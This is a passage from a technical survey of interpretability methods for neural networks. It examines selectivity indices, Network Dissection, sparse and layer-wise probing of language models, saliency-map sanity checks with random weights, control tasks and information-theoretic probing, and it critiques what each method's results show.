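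Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found real neurons like this in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They recorded activations for the 721,536 images that the network classified correctly. One unit had an index of 0.92 for monarch butterflies. It also had high precision, which is measured using only the 60 images that activate a unit most. Of those images, 59 were monarchs. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if its precision exceeded 0.75.

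But the dataset contained 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold that let through only the top 60 images would catch 5% of them, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues then chose the threshold that best balanced missed monarchs against false alarms. They report that over 99% of the images above it were not monarchs, though their other figures for the unit imply slightly under 99%. The index is still high because more than four fifths of all images gave an activation of exactly zero, which keeps the average for other classes low. There were about 580 other images for every monarch, so even if only a small share of them activated the unit, they would outnumber the monarchs.

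High scores were common. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units that Gale and colleagues examined had an index above 0.9. Yet even for the unit that did best on a stricter test, only 8% of the monarch images activated it more strongly than every image of something else. Gale and colleagues conclude that such units respond to unknown features that are somewhat more common in one class. They also accept that how selective a "detector" must be is a question of terminology. A unit that is useless as a detector by itself could still help the network when combined with others.

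The index can also be high because a neuron is rarely active. A neuron that responds to only one image in the whole dataset has an index of 1. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded a high index. At the strongest settings, the index and precision no longer consistently rose together in one network. They suggest this happened because making activity sparse can raise the index without raising precision.

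### Overlap with labelled regions

For image classifiers, a finer test is whether a unit is active in the right part of the picture. *Network Dissection* (2017) introduced a method that uses images with pixel-by-pixel labels for colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes. For each unit, the researchers find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. They mark the regions above that threshold and compare them with the regions labelled with a concept:

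overlap score = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region

Network Dissection scores a unit against a concept by intersection over union, totaling the pixels over all the images before dividing. The extended account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), counts a unit as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that this threshold is surprisingly low and that the method's developers do not justify it. Suppose, for example, that buses cover 10,000 pixels across all the images and the unit's region covers 1,000. If 450 of the unit's pixels fall on buses, the score is 450 / 10,550 = 0.043. The unit counts as a bus detector, although more than half of its region lies outside the buses and the region covers less than 5% of the bus pixels.

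The threshold is stricter than it looks, however. The unit's region is so small that it could score at most 0.1 in this example, even if all of it fell on buses. A region placed at random would score about 0.005. A score of 0.043 is good evidence that the unit's activity is associated with buses, but not that the unit reliably distinguishes buses from everything else.

Gale and colleagues examined the units with the highest bus scores in three networks, and none reached a precision of 0.75. Their test could understate a unit's precision, because each ImageNet photograph has only one label, and a response to a bus in the background of a street scene would not count as correct. The overlap score covers only labelled concepts, so a unit that responds consistently to an unlabelled pattern will look uninterpretable.

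### How few neurons suffice

Sparse probing looks for the smallest group of neurons that can predict a given property. Trying every possible group would take far too long, so researchers usually train a linear probe with a penalty on its weights and rank the neurons by the size of their weights in the probe. They can then train new probes on the top one, two or ten neurons and see how quickly accuracy approaches that of the full probe.

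Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) explain in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* that the neurons a probe selects depend on the penalty applied to its weights. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and sets most of them to zero, leaving a few neurons. An L2 penalty adds up the squares and tends to spread the weight over neurons that carry similar information. Suppose two neurons always have identical activations and their weights must add up to 1. The L2 penalty is ½ if they share the weight equally and 1 if one neuron gets it all, so the probe shares the weight. The L1 penalty is 1 in both cases, so which neuron gets the weight is arbitrary.

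A sparse probe can show that a few neurons are enough to predict a property, but not that the other neurons lack the information. Ranking neurons by their probe weights is also misleading if their activations are on different scales, because a neuron with small activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect. Sajjad and colleagues recommend rescaling the activations first, since their spread differs greatly between layers.

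Another approach fits a bell curve to the activations for each label. Researchers can then derive a probe for any group of neurons without retraining. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a study using this method found that a few neurons reliably encode most linguistic attributes. Sajjad and colleagues note that activations do not always follow a bell curve and that finding the best group of neurons still requires a compute-intensive search.

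### Comparing layers in language models

Much of the early probing work on language models studied BERT, which Google released in 2018. It suggested a hierarchy in which spelling and word forms are easiest to read in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning near the top. A well-known probe by Hewitt and Manning (2019) recovered a sentence's grammatical tree from a linear transformation of BERT's activations. Niu and colleagues (2022) later argued that depth alone doesn't explain where different kinds of linguistic knowledge appear.

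Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, extended this work to 25 models, from BERT to models with 8 billion parameters, and to six languages. They trained probes for two properties of a word. Its lexeme is the dictionary word it belongs to, so "walk" and "walked" share a lexeme. Its inflection is its grammatical form, so "walked" and "jumped" share an inflection. For each layer, they trained a linear probe and an MLP with 64 hidden units. These are the linear probes' accuracies in English:

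| Model | Property | Start | 25% depth | Middle | 75% depth | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | Inflection | 93% | 97% | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| BERT Base | Lexeme | 86% | 77% | 67% | 56% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Inflection | 91% | 97% | 97% | 98% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lexeme | 86% | 79% | 80% | 82% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Inflection | 92% | 98% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lexeme | 92% | 95% | 77% | 81% | 78% |

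Inflection remains easy to decode in every layer, while the lexeme becomes harder to decode with depth, much more so in BERT than in the larger recent models. Li and Subramani suggest that models keep grammatical information because it constrains what can come next, and retain less about the identity of the current word. They add that the lexeme task is harder because it has far more possible answers, many of them rare. This difficulty could explain why lexeme accuracy is lower than inflection accuracy, but it can't alone explain the decline across layers, because the words and labels are the same in every layer.

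Some of the decline in the linear probe's accuracy reflects a change in how the model encodes the lexeme. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the linear probe identified the lexeme 61% of the time and the MLP probe 90%, so most of the information was still there, but a weighted sum could extract less of it.

Li and Subramani also report selectivity, but of probes. Class selectivity compares one neuron's responses to different classes, whereas probe selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on a control task, for which they gave each word form an arbitrary label. In the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe scored 97% on inflection and 49% on the arbitrary labels, a probe selectivity of 0.48. If a property is spread over many neurons, a probe on the layer can be highly selective even though every neuron has a low class selectivity index.

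Li and Subramani describe the selectivity of lexeme probes as close to zero and conclude that the high accuracy in early layers mostly reflects surface correlations. However, their tables show values up to 0.18 in English and 0.22 in Russian for linear probes. The control task is also a poor comparison here because most word forms belong to only one lexeme, so a probe that recognises the word form can learn either the lexeme or the arbitrary label. In Chinese, where words barely change form, the two tasks are almost the same, and the linear probes' selectivity is within 0.003 of zero. Low selectivity is therefore weak evidence about whether the model groups "walk" with "walked".

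Other studies find different patterns across layers, depending on the property and the model. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a linear probe identifies the input token very well in the earliest layers, but its accuracy later falls, partly recovers and falls again near the end. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) finds that, for a broad set of multilingual text tasks, probes work best about 70% of the way through the layers in Qwen3 models and about 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. Choosing the best layer and the best place within it raised accuracy by up to 4 percentage points.

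*How Much is Left?* (2026) used probes to predict how many tokens a model had left to write. In Qwen3-4B, the probes' error decreased mostly over the middle third of the network and then levelled off, and a probe that read all the layers together beat every single-layer probe. Earlier researchers had found layers 8 to 15 most informative for a similar task. The 2026 paper concludes that the most informative layers depend on the set-up. The layer where a probe does best is therefore weak evidence of where the model computes the property.

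### What a probe's success or failure shows

High accuracy on new examples shows only that this kind of probe can extract the property from these activations on similar data. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) goes further. It describes a probe that used layer 12 of Llama-3-8B to separate true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, and infers that the model is determining whether a statement is true by that stage. But the test statements were unambiguous, and the probe would also succeed if it detected something that usually accompanies truth, such as how familiar a claim is. Even if the layer distinguishes true from false, the model may not use the distinction.

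Li and Subramani changed the activations by adding a vector that pointed from one inflection towards another. In most models, this changed the linear probe's prediction at least 98% of the time. However, they measured the effect on the probe, not on the text the model generated. Since the probe predicts inflection from the same activations, adding a large enough vector in the right direction will change its prediction whether or not the model uses the information.

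Low accuracy is weak evidence that a property is absent, partly because the researcher may have looked in the wrong place. Li and Subramani applied their probes only to the last token of each word. For Russian words in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the linear probe identified the lexeme only 32% of the time at the start of the network, but 90% of the time a quarter of the way through. This is likely because the model splits many Russian words into several tokens, and the last token contains little information about the others until later layers combine them. The information was in the network from the start, but in earlier tokens that the probe did not read.

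Low accuracy can also result from the probe itself. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the linear probe identified the English lexeme 53% of the time and the MLP only 7.5%. Had Li and Subramani trained only the MLP, they might have concluded that the layer retained almost no information about the word's identity. The MLP did worse than the linear probe in the last layer of 13 of the 20 models in their English results, although MLPs are supposed to be more powerful probes. One possible cause is that this MLP passes everything through only 64 hidden units but has to distinguish thousands of lexemes.

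A probe's failure is more informative when the same kind of probe, trained on the same examples, succeeds elsewhere in the network. The truth probe worked best in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and less well in later ones. This is reasonable evidence that truth becomes harder to extract linearly, but *Understanding Large Language Models* notes that the later layers may have either lost the information or stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot separate.

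## Tests on random weights and random labels

Probe results, whether successes or failures, need a comparison, and so do plausible saliency maps. If a method gives the same finding for a trained network and for one that has learned nothing, the finding is not evidence for a claim about what the trained network learned. The finding would have been just as likely if the claim were false, so it fails Mayo's standard for a severe test. Researchers can easily build such comparisons by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, or by keeping the network and replacing the labels with arbitrary ones.

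*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Other researchers have since obtained plausible-looking results from neural networks with random weights, using saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders (which learn a set of directions and rebuild each activation from a few of them).

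### Saliency maps of networks that learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known comparison for saliency in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing. In the cascading version of the test, they replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers, recomputed the saliency map, then did the same for the next layer down, and continued until no trained weights remained, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. In a second version, they randomised only one layer each time and left the others as trained.

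They measured how much each map changed mainly by rank correlation, which compares how two maps order the pixels by score. It is 1 if the orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. As a check, they compared the gradient maps of 50 images against pure noise, and the average correlation was within 0.001 of zero.

In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead of randomising the weights. Each network trained on shuffled labels reached over 95% accuracy on its training images, which it could do only by memorising them, and did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared each network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

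| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes somewhat but still highlights the object |

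Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also stayed the same when the weights were random. Guided backpropagation failed in the same way on a medical network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, where its maps looked virtually the same with trained and random weights.

The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. Suppose four pixels score 4, −3, 2 and −1, and randomising the weights changes the scores to −4, −3, 2 and 1. The absolute values are unchanged, so a rank correlation that ignores signs is still 1, although two pixels have switched between raising the output and lowering it. In Inception v3, the correlation with signs fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Without signs it stayed high, and a person could still make out the bird in the map after several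 more steps of randomisation.

### Why a random network can outline a bird

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness using a fixed procedure, with no network or training. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. To explain the resemblance, they worked out the gradient for a simple network that applies the same 3 × 3 filter at every position in the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest.

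In this network, the gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights connecting it to whichever of the nine surrounding units are active. Where the brightness is uniform, the nine units are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel in the region gets the same gradient. At an edge, only some of the units are active, and the gradient differs from that of the surrounding pixels. This happens with random filter weights too. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that something similar happens in networks with many layers.

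Gradient × input has a further problem because randomising the network changes the gradient but not the input. The background pixels in an MNIST image are exactly zero, so their attribution is zero whatever the weights, and the digit always stands out.

The same thing happens with gradient × activation inside a network. Every inactive unit scores zero, and randomising the layers above it leaves it inactive. A list of the highest-scoring units therefore partly reflects which units were active. Comparing that list with a ranking by activation alone shows what the gradient adds.

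### What passing or failing depends on

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network's map may highlight it too, because there is nothing else to highlight. The two maps can then look alike even if the method represents each network faithfully. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding, because the choice of task affects both what the network learns and what the images contain.

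They designed tasks that separate the two. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit image, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition. In another, they combined two small photographs into one image, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend on only one of them. A network trained on these pairs got about 77% right. Its guided backpropagation maps highlighted the espresso, which determined the label, while a random network's maps highlighted both photographs. The plain gradient gave the same pattern.

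These cases refute the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network's weights. Yona and Greenfeld judged their maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues warn against, but seeing which of two photographs a map highlights is easier than comparing the fine detail of two birds. For ordinary photographs of one central object, however, the maps from trained and random networks still match, so a map of the object is no evidence of what the network learned.

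The results also depend on how similarity is measured. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, but its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation on a measure called structural similarity. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the cascading test to a newer kind of image classifier and finds more similarity with Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, than with rank correlation.

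The order in which the layers are randomized also matters. Cascading randomization starts at the output, so the early layers stay trained until the last steps. Suppose the first layer's output doesn't depend on the border of any image. The true gradient at the border is then zero regardless of the later layers' weights, and a correct method has to keep showing zero there until the cascade reaches the first layer. Some similarity to the original map in the early steps therefore doesn't mean that a method is flawed. This explanation no longer applies once every weight is random, and guided backpropagation fails at that point too.

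Passing the test shows that the map depends on the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* goes further, concluding from the low similarity it found that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But a method that produced fresh noise every time would also have low similarity. The plain gradient passes the test even though it scores the unit that determines the output in the toy network at h1 = 1 as zero.

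One method passing a test doesn't mean related methods will pass it either. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compared maps of the same chest X-rays before and after the final stage of training, using 2,430 images that three networks classified correctly both times. With LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, InceptionV3's maps overlapped more than DenseNet201's (0.78 against 0.70). With Grad-CAM++, another relative, InceptionV3's maps overlapped less (0.64 against 0.69). So how much a map changes when the weights change depends partly on the method.

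### Control tasks

A probe may score highly because of its own ability to learn the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring that ability by giving the probe a task it can learn only by memorising.

Their main example is part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 real tags at random, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred:

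| Word | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| "run" in "They run daily" | Verb | Adverb |
| "run" in "The run ended" | Noun | Adverb |
| "daily" in "They run daily" | Adverb | Verb |
| "ended" in "The run ended" | Verb | Pronoun |

Grammar doesn't help predict the control tags. The probe has to identify the word from the activations and memorise its tag, so it does no better than chance on words missing from the training text. Each word must keep the same tag throughout. If "run" got a new random tag at every occurrence, no probe could beat chance on new text, and the task would not measure memorisation.

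Hewitt and Liang applied both tasks to the first layer of ELMo, a language model released in 2018. They also tested a harder property, which word in the sentence each word grammatically depends on. In the control version, each vocabulary word always points to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, again at random. The probes had their default settings except where the table gives a smaller size:

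| Property | Probe | Real task | Control task | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Grammatical dependence | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Grammatical dependence | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
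| Grammatical dependence | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |

(A bilinear probe scores each pair of words by multiplying their two activation vectors through a learned matrix. It is the closest thing to a linear probe for a property of pairs.)

On part of speech, the large MLP scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the arbitrary one. Its score is therefore poor evidence that ELMo's representations are organised by part of speech. Dropout, a common way of restraining a probe by switching off random units during training, didn't improve the MLP's selectivity, which was 4.1 with dropout. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units did improve selectivity and barely reduced accuracy on the real task.

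Selectivity measures how much a probe could memorise, but it doesn't show how much the probe memorised when it learned the real tags. The two probes' mistakes give a hint. The MLP often labelled "Systems" in a company's name as a plural proper noun, whereas the linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detected the final -s and the proper noun separately and combined them itself. If so, it built the category from separate features in the activations, as the MLP did when it compared the toy network's two inputs.

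On the harder property, the MLPs have low selectivity but the best accuracy. A bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure, and a researcher who chose the most selective probe would then miss it.

### Negative selectivity and what the control measures

Hewitt and Liang took ELMo's vectors for single words, which carry no information about the surrounding sentence, and passed them through context-reading layers with random weights. On grammatical dependence, selectivity (accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the arbitrary control task) was −4.3 for the bilinear probe and −9.0 for the MLP. The MLP got 86.5% on the real task, which implies 95.5% on the control task.

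The control task was easier with random layers. Its answer is always one of three positions and depends on the identity of one word, which random layers leave easy to read. The real task's answer depends on the rest of the sentence, which those layers had not learned to analyse. A negative or zero value therefore doesn't mean that the activations lack the property, because the two tasks can differ in difficulty for reasons that have little to do with memorising.

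The method also assumes that success on the control task comes from the probe alone. If so, a probe should learn the arbitrary labels equally well from any activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after testing a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.5% on arbitrary part-of-speech tags, 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. By selectivity, it was the worst of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion.

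Control accuracy depends on how easily the probe can identify the word as well as on the probe's capacity. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the same linear probe scores about 76% on the control tags when applied to the untrained network, 71% on ELMo's first layer and 65% on its second.

The first layer gives slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second has higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe on the first layer relies more on recognising individual words. If so, the small difference in accuracy doesn't show that the first layer represents part of speech better.

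Selectivity can therefore also rise while the property itself gets no easier to decode. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) use selectivity to measure how decodable a property is at 19 points in a model's training. If word identity becomes harder to decode between two of those points, selectivity rises even when accuracy on the real task doesn't change. They also compare selectivity with the raw scores, which show whether task accuracy rose or control accuracy fell.

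*Understanding AI from the Inside* states that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. This is reasonable if it means that the probe does more than memorise, but too strong as a claim about what a given layer has learned. The linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6 for part of speech even on the untrained context layers. The word vectors beneath those layers were trained, and words with the same part of speech tend to have similar vectors, so real tags are easier to learn than arbitrary ones.

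A control has to match whatever the probe could memorise, which isn't always the individual word. For properties of word pairs, Wang and colleagues give each pair an arbitrary label. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed activations from many points in a model's written reasoning about the same question. These activations are strongly correlated, so a probe could learn to recognise the question as a shortcut. They prevented this by testing each probe only on questions it had not seen.

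### Comparing one trained network with a hundred random ones

Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo with a single untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, released in December 2025 and since revised, turns that comparison into a statistical test. The researcher gives the network random weights B times, trains a fresh probe on each version and counts how many score at least as well as the probe on the trained network:

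p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as well) / (B + 1)

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network's score would be another draw from the same distribution as the random networks' scores. With B = 100 random networks, each of the 101 networks would be equally likely to score highest, so the chance that the trained one does is at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. This is the smallest p-value the test can give. If three random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

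The paper uses B = 100 on three tasks. In the first, linear probes used BERT's activations, averaged over the words of the text, to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin in every layer. No layer differed significantly from the random networks, although the gap grew in the later layers.

In the second, probes predicted the part of speech of single words, again from BERT. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers scored significantly above the random networks. Their advantage over the random networks was also much smaller than their advantage over a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.

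The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the random versions kept the model's trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. Probes were scored by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. R² was about 0.45 for the token vectors, before any layer had processed them, and fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. Probes on the trained layers scored slightly higher than those on the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

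That last figure divides the improvement by the spread among random networks, so a modest gain in R² amounts to many standard deviations if those networks all score almost the same. It is strong evidence that training the layers made location easier to read, but not that the improvement was large. Most of what the probe reads was already in the token vectors.

*Dead Salmons* claims that no false findings of this type can remain if the comparison randomises all the weights. That can't be quite right, because at the usual 5% threshold, one test in twenty will be significant by chance on a network that learned nothing. A researcher who tests 12 layers separately would get at least one such result 46% of the time if the tests were independent, so the correction the salmon study called for is still necessary.

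The baseline can also be less certain than it looks. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used probes to test whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. He estimated how well a probe could separate the questions by surface differences alone, subtracted this baseline from the probe's score, and compared the remainder with results for shuffled labels. One test gave p = 0.0075. But when he re-estimated the baseline with different random splits of the data, it varied more than the shuffled results did. Accounting for that variation raised p to 0.0745, and he withdrew the finding. In his simulations, keeping one fitted probe for all shuffles gave too many false positives, so researchers should retrain the probe for each shuffle.

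### Why beating chance is easier than beating a random network

The outputs of a network with random weights still depend on its input, because each word gets its own fixed vector. These vectors are easy to tell apart. BERT's have 768 numbers, and two random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine of only about 0.04 (1 means identical directions, 0 means perpendicular). Suppose a review of 100 words contains "terrible" once. A probe that measures how much of that word's direction is in the sum of the review's word vectors gets a signal of 1 from "terrible" and noise of about 0.36 from the other words. The probe can learn that "terrible" goes with bad reviews even though the network is untrained. Random layers make this information less clear but don't necessarily destroy it.

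Random guessing is thus too weak a baseline for the claim that a network has learned to represent sentiment, because a probe could beat it using only the words themselves.

A property can be present in a trained network even if a probe predicts it no better from that network's activations than from those of random networks. If the probe predicts the property well, and equally well, from both, the property is extractable from both. *Dead Salmons* makes this point about the layers of BERT that did not pass the part-of-speech test. A non-significant result may also mean that the test was too weak to detect a real gain.

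A network can use a property even when p is high. In the toy network, h1 copies x1, and h1 alone determines the output. If each of the 100 random versions multiplied x1 by some nonzero number instead, a probe could still read x1 from every one of them without error. All 100 would match the original network, so p would be 101/101 = 1. The test measures what training added, so it cannot detect that the network uses information already in its input.

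What a comparison does show depends on what the researcher leaves in place:

| What becomes random | What stays the same | What a better score than this supports |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | The architecture and the inputs | Training made the property easier to read |
| The layers above the token vectors | The trained token vectors as well | Training those layers made it easier to read |
| The probe's labels, one per word | The network and the identity of each word | The probe does more than memorise words |
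| The probe's labels, one per example | The network and the inputs | The link between activations and labels is not due to chance |
| The axes of the activation space, by rotation | Everything the layer contains | The finding depends on individual units |

*Dead Salmons* suggests randomly rotating a layer's activations as a comparison that takes little compute and needs no new networks. The rotation mixes the neurons while keeping all their information, so it is useful for testing claims about single neurons. It doesn't help with an ordinary linear probe on the whole layer, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives the same accuracy.

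### Explanations that fit equally well

*Dead Salmons* calls its own test a low bar because a result that no random network would give may still have several explanations. It traces this ambiguity to two causes.

The first is underspecification, in which many predictive explanations fit the same observations. It mainly affects probes, saliency and sparse autoencoders. For example, a sparse probe chooses arbitrarily between two identical neurons. Researchers have also altered images to produce arbitrary saliency maps without changing the network's output. The remedy is to narrow the range of explanations allowed, such as by limiting the probe's size.

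The second is overdetermination, in which the network actually contains several mechanisms, each enough to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects methods that intervene on the network. *Dead Salmons* illustrates it with a network that copies an input X, either 0 or 1, into two units A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. An explanation that contains only A reproduces every output, and so does one that contains only B. The two are equally simple, so preferring simpler explanations doesn't help to choose between them.

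Further interventions can distinguish these explanations. With X at 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1, which the explanation with only B fails to predict. Setting B to 1 likewise refutes the explanation with only A, leaving the one with both units. A researcher can see which interventions to try in this small network, but in a large one the backup mechanisms may operate only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that reveal them is an unsolved problem.

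## Information-theoretic probing

A probe's accuracy depends on its capacity and training data as well as on the activations it is given, and control tasks only partly correct for this. Mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another, avoids this dependence because it is defined without a probe. But because it also ignores how hard the information is to extract, it can't distinguish a trained network's activations from the raw input text. Later measures therefore limit the probe's complexity or the number of examples it can learn from.

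### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

If a reader assigns probability p to the label that turns out to be correct, that label costs −log₂ p bits. A probability of ½ costs 1 bit, ¼ costs 2 bits, and certainty costs nothing. The entropy of a property T, written H(T), is the average cost for a reader who knows only how common each value of T is. The conditional entropy, H(T|R), is the average cost for a reader who also sees the activations R and makes the best possible use of them. Mutual information is the number of bits saved:

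I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that this is what probing should estimate. Nobody can compute H(T|R) directly, because that requires the true probability of every label given every activation vector. But a trained probe supplies its own probabilities, and its average cost per label, the cross-entropy loss, is

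loss = H(T|R) + KL

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits the reader needs when using the probe's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is never negative, so H(T) minus the loss can't exceed the mutual information. For English part of speech, H(T) is 3.61 bits. A deep probe on the activations of multilingual BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits on new text, so the mutual information is at least about 3.38 bits.

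This argument contradicts the usual advice to keep probes simple. Suppose a simpler probe on the same activations had a loss of 0.40 bits. The estimate would then be that the mutual information is at least 3.21 bits, which is a correct but looser lower bound. A researcher estimating mutual information should therefore use whichever probe has the lowest loss on new examples, however complex it is.

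Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that the activations contain linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn to predict a property only from activations that carry information about it. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since people have to memorise words to know a language.

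### Why no layer adds information

Let S be the sentence that BERT reads. The data-processing inequality applies here because a reader who has S can run BERT on it and then apply the best possible reader of R to the result. Whatever R allows, S allows too, so

I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S)

Suppose that no two sentences give the same activations. A reader with unlimited resources could then work out the sentence from its activations and apply the best possible reader of S. The inequality therefore also holds in the other direction, so BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text does.

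Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption mild. There are infinitely many more vectors of real numbers than there are sentences, so two sentences have essentially no chance of getting exactly the same vector. They set aside the limited precision with which computers store numbers. The argument applies equally to an untrained network with random weights, provided that different sentences give different activations. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example, a table that assigns every sentence its own whole number. This table has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's activations do.

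Pimentel and colleagues accept that, under their definition, probing a whole sentence's activations for syntax makes no sense, because the answer is known in advance. Mutual information therefore gives "encoded" an exact meaning, but we learn little about a layer by establishing that it encodes a property in this sense.

The claim is more informative for a small component, from which nobody could recover the input. If the inputs to the toy network are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, h2 has 1 bit of mutual information with x2, and h1 has none. The equality holds for the two units together but not for either one alone.

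### Control functions and information gain

Pimentel and colleagues also looked for a comparison that would put their estimates in context. A control function, c, discards part of what the activations contain. Theirs keeps only the identity of the word and replaces the activations with a fixed vector for that word, for example from fastText, a method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. The information gain is the number of bits lost in the process:

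gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

They estimated it by training a separate probe on each kind of vector and subtracting the losses. They did this for eleven languages and two properties, part of speech and the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object. These are some of their results, in bits:

| Language and property | H(T) | Loss with BERT | Loss with fastText | Estimated gain |
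|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, part of speech | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Korean, part of speech | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Turkish, part of speech | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| English, grammatical relation | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Turkish, grammatical relation | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |

For part of speech, the estimated gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages. Most words have one usual part of speech, so the word alone is usually enough to identify it. For grammatical relations, the gain was positive in every language and largest in English, where BERT provided 4.03 bits, about 16% more than fastText's 3.48. Pimentel and colleagues describe this as 12% more information than the baseline, but 12% is the gain as a share of H(T).

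The true gain can't be negative, because c(R) is computed from R, but the estimated gain can be, because each loss is too high by its own KL term. The estimate is too low if the probe falls further short of the ideal on BERT's activations than on the fastText vectors, and too high in the opposite case, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true gain.

Perfect probes would remove this error, but they could not distinguish between networks that preserve their input. If the sentence can be recovered from R, the true gain is the information the sentence provides about a word's grammar beyond what the word itself provides. That amount depends on the language, such as English or Turkish, so it is the same for every such network. Pimentel and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves and suggest that researchers concentrate on how easily information can be extracted, but they do not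 define ease of extraction.

A control task replaces the labels and a control function replaces the activations, but the two comparisons are closely related. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, measured both in loss instead of accuracy and worked out how far each estimate is from the quantity it is meant to approximate. Apart from a constant, the error is the same in both cases:

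error = KL on the real task − KL on the control

Both comparisons therefore work well if the probe falls short of the ideal by about the same amount on the real task and on the control.

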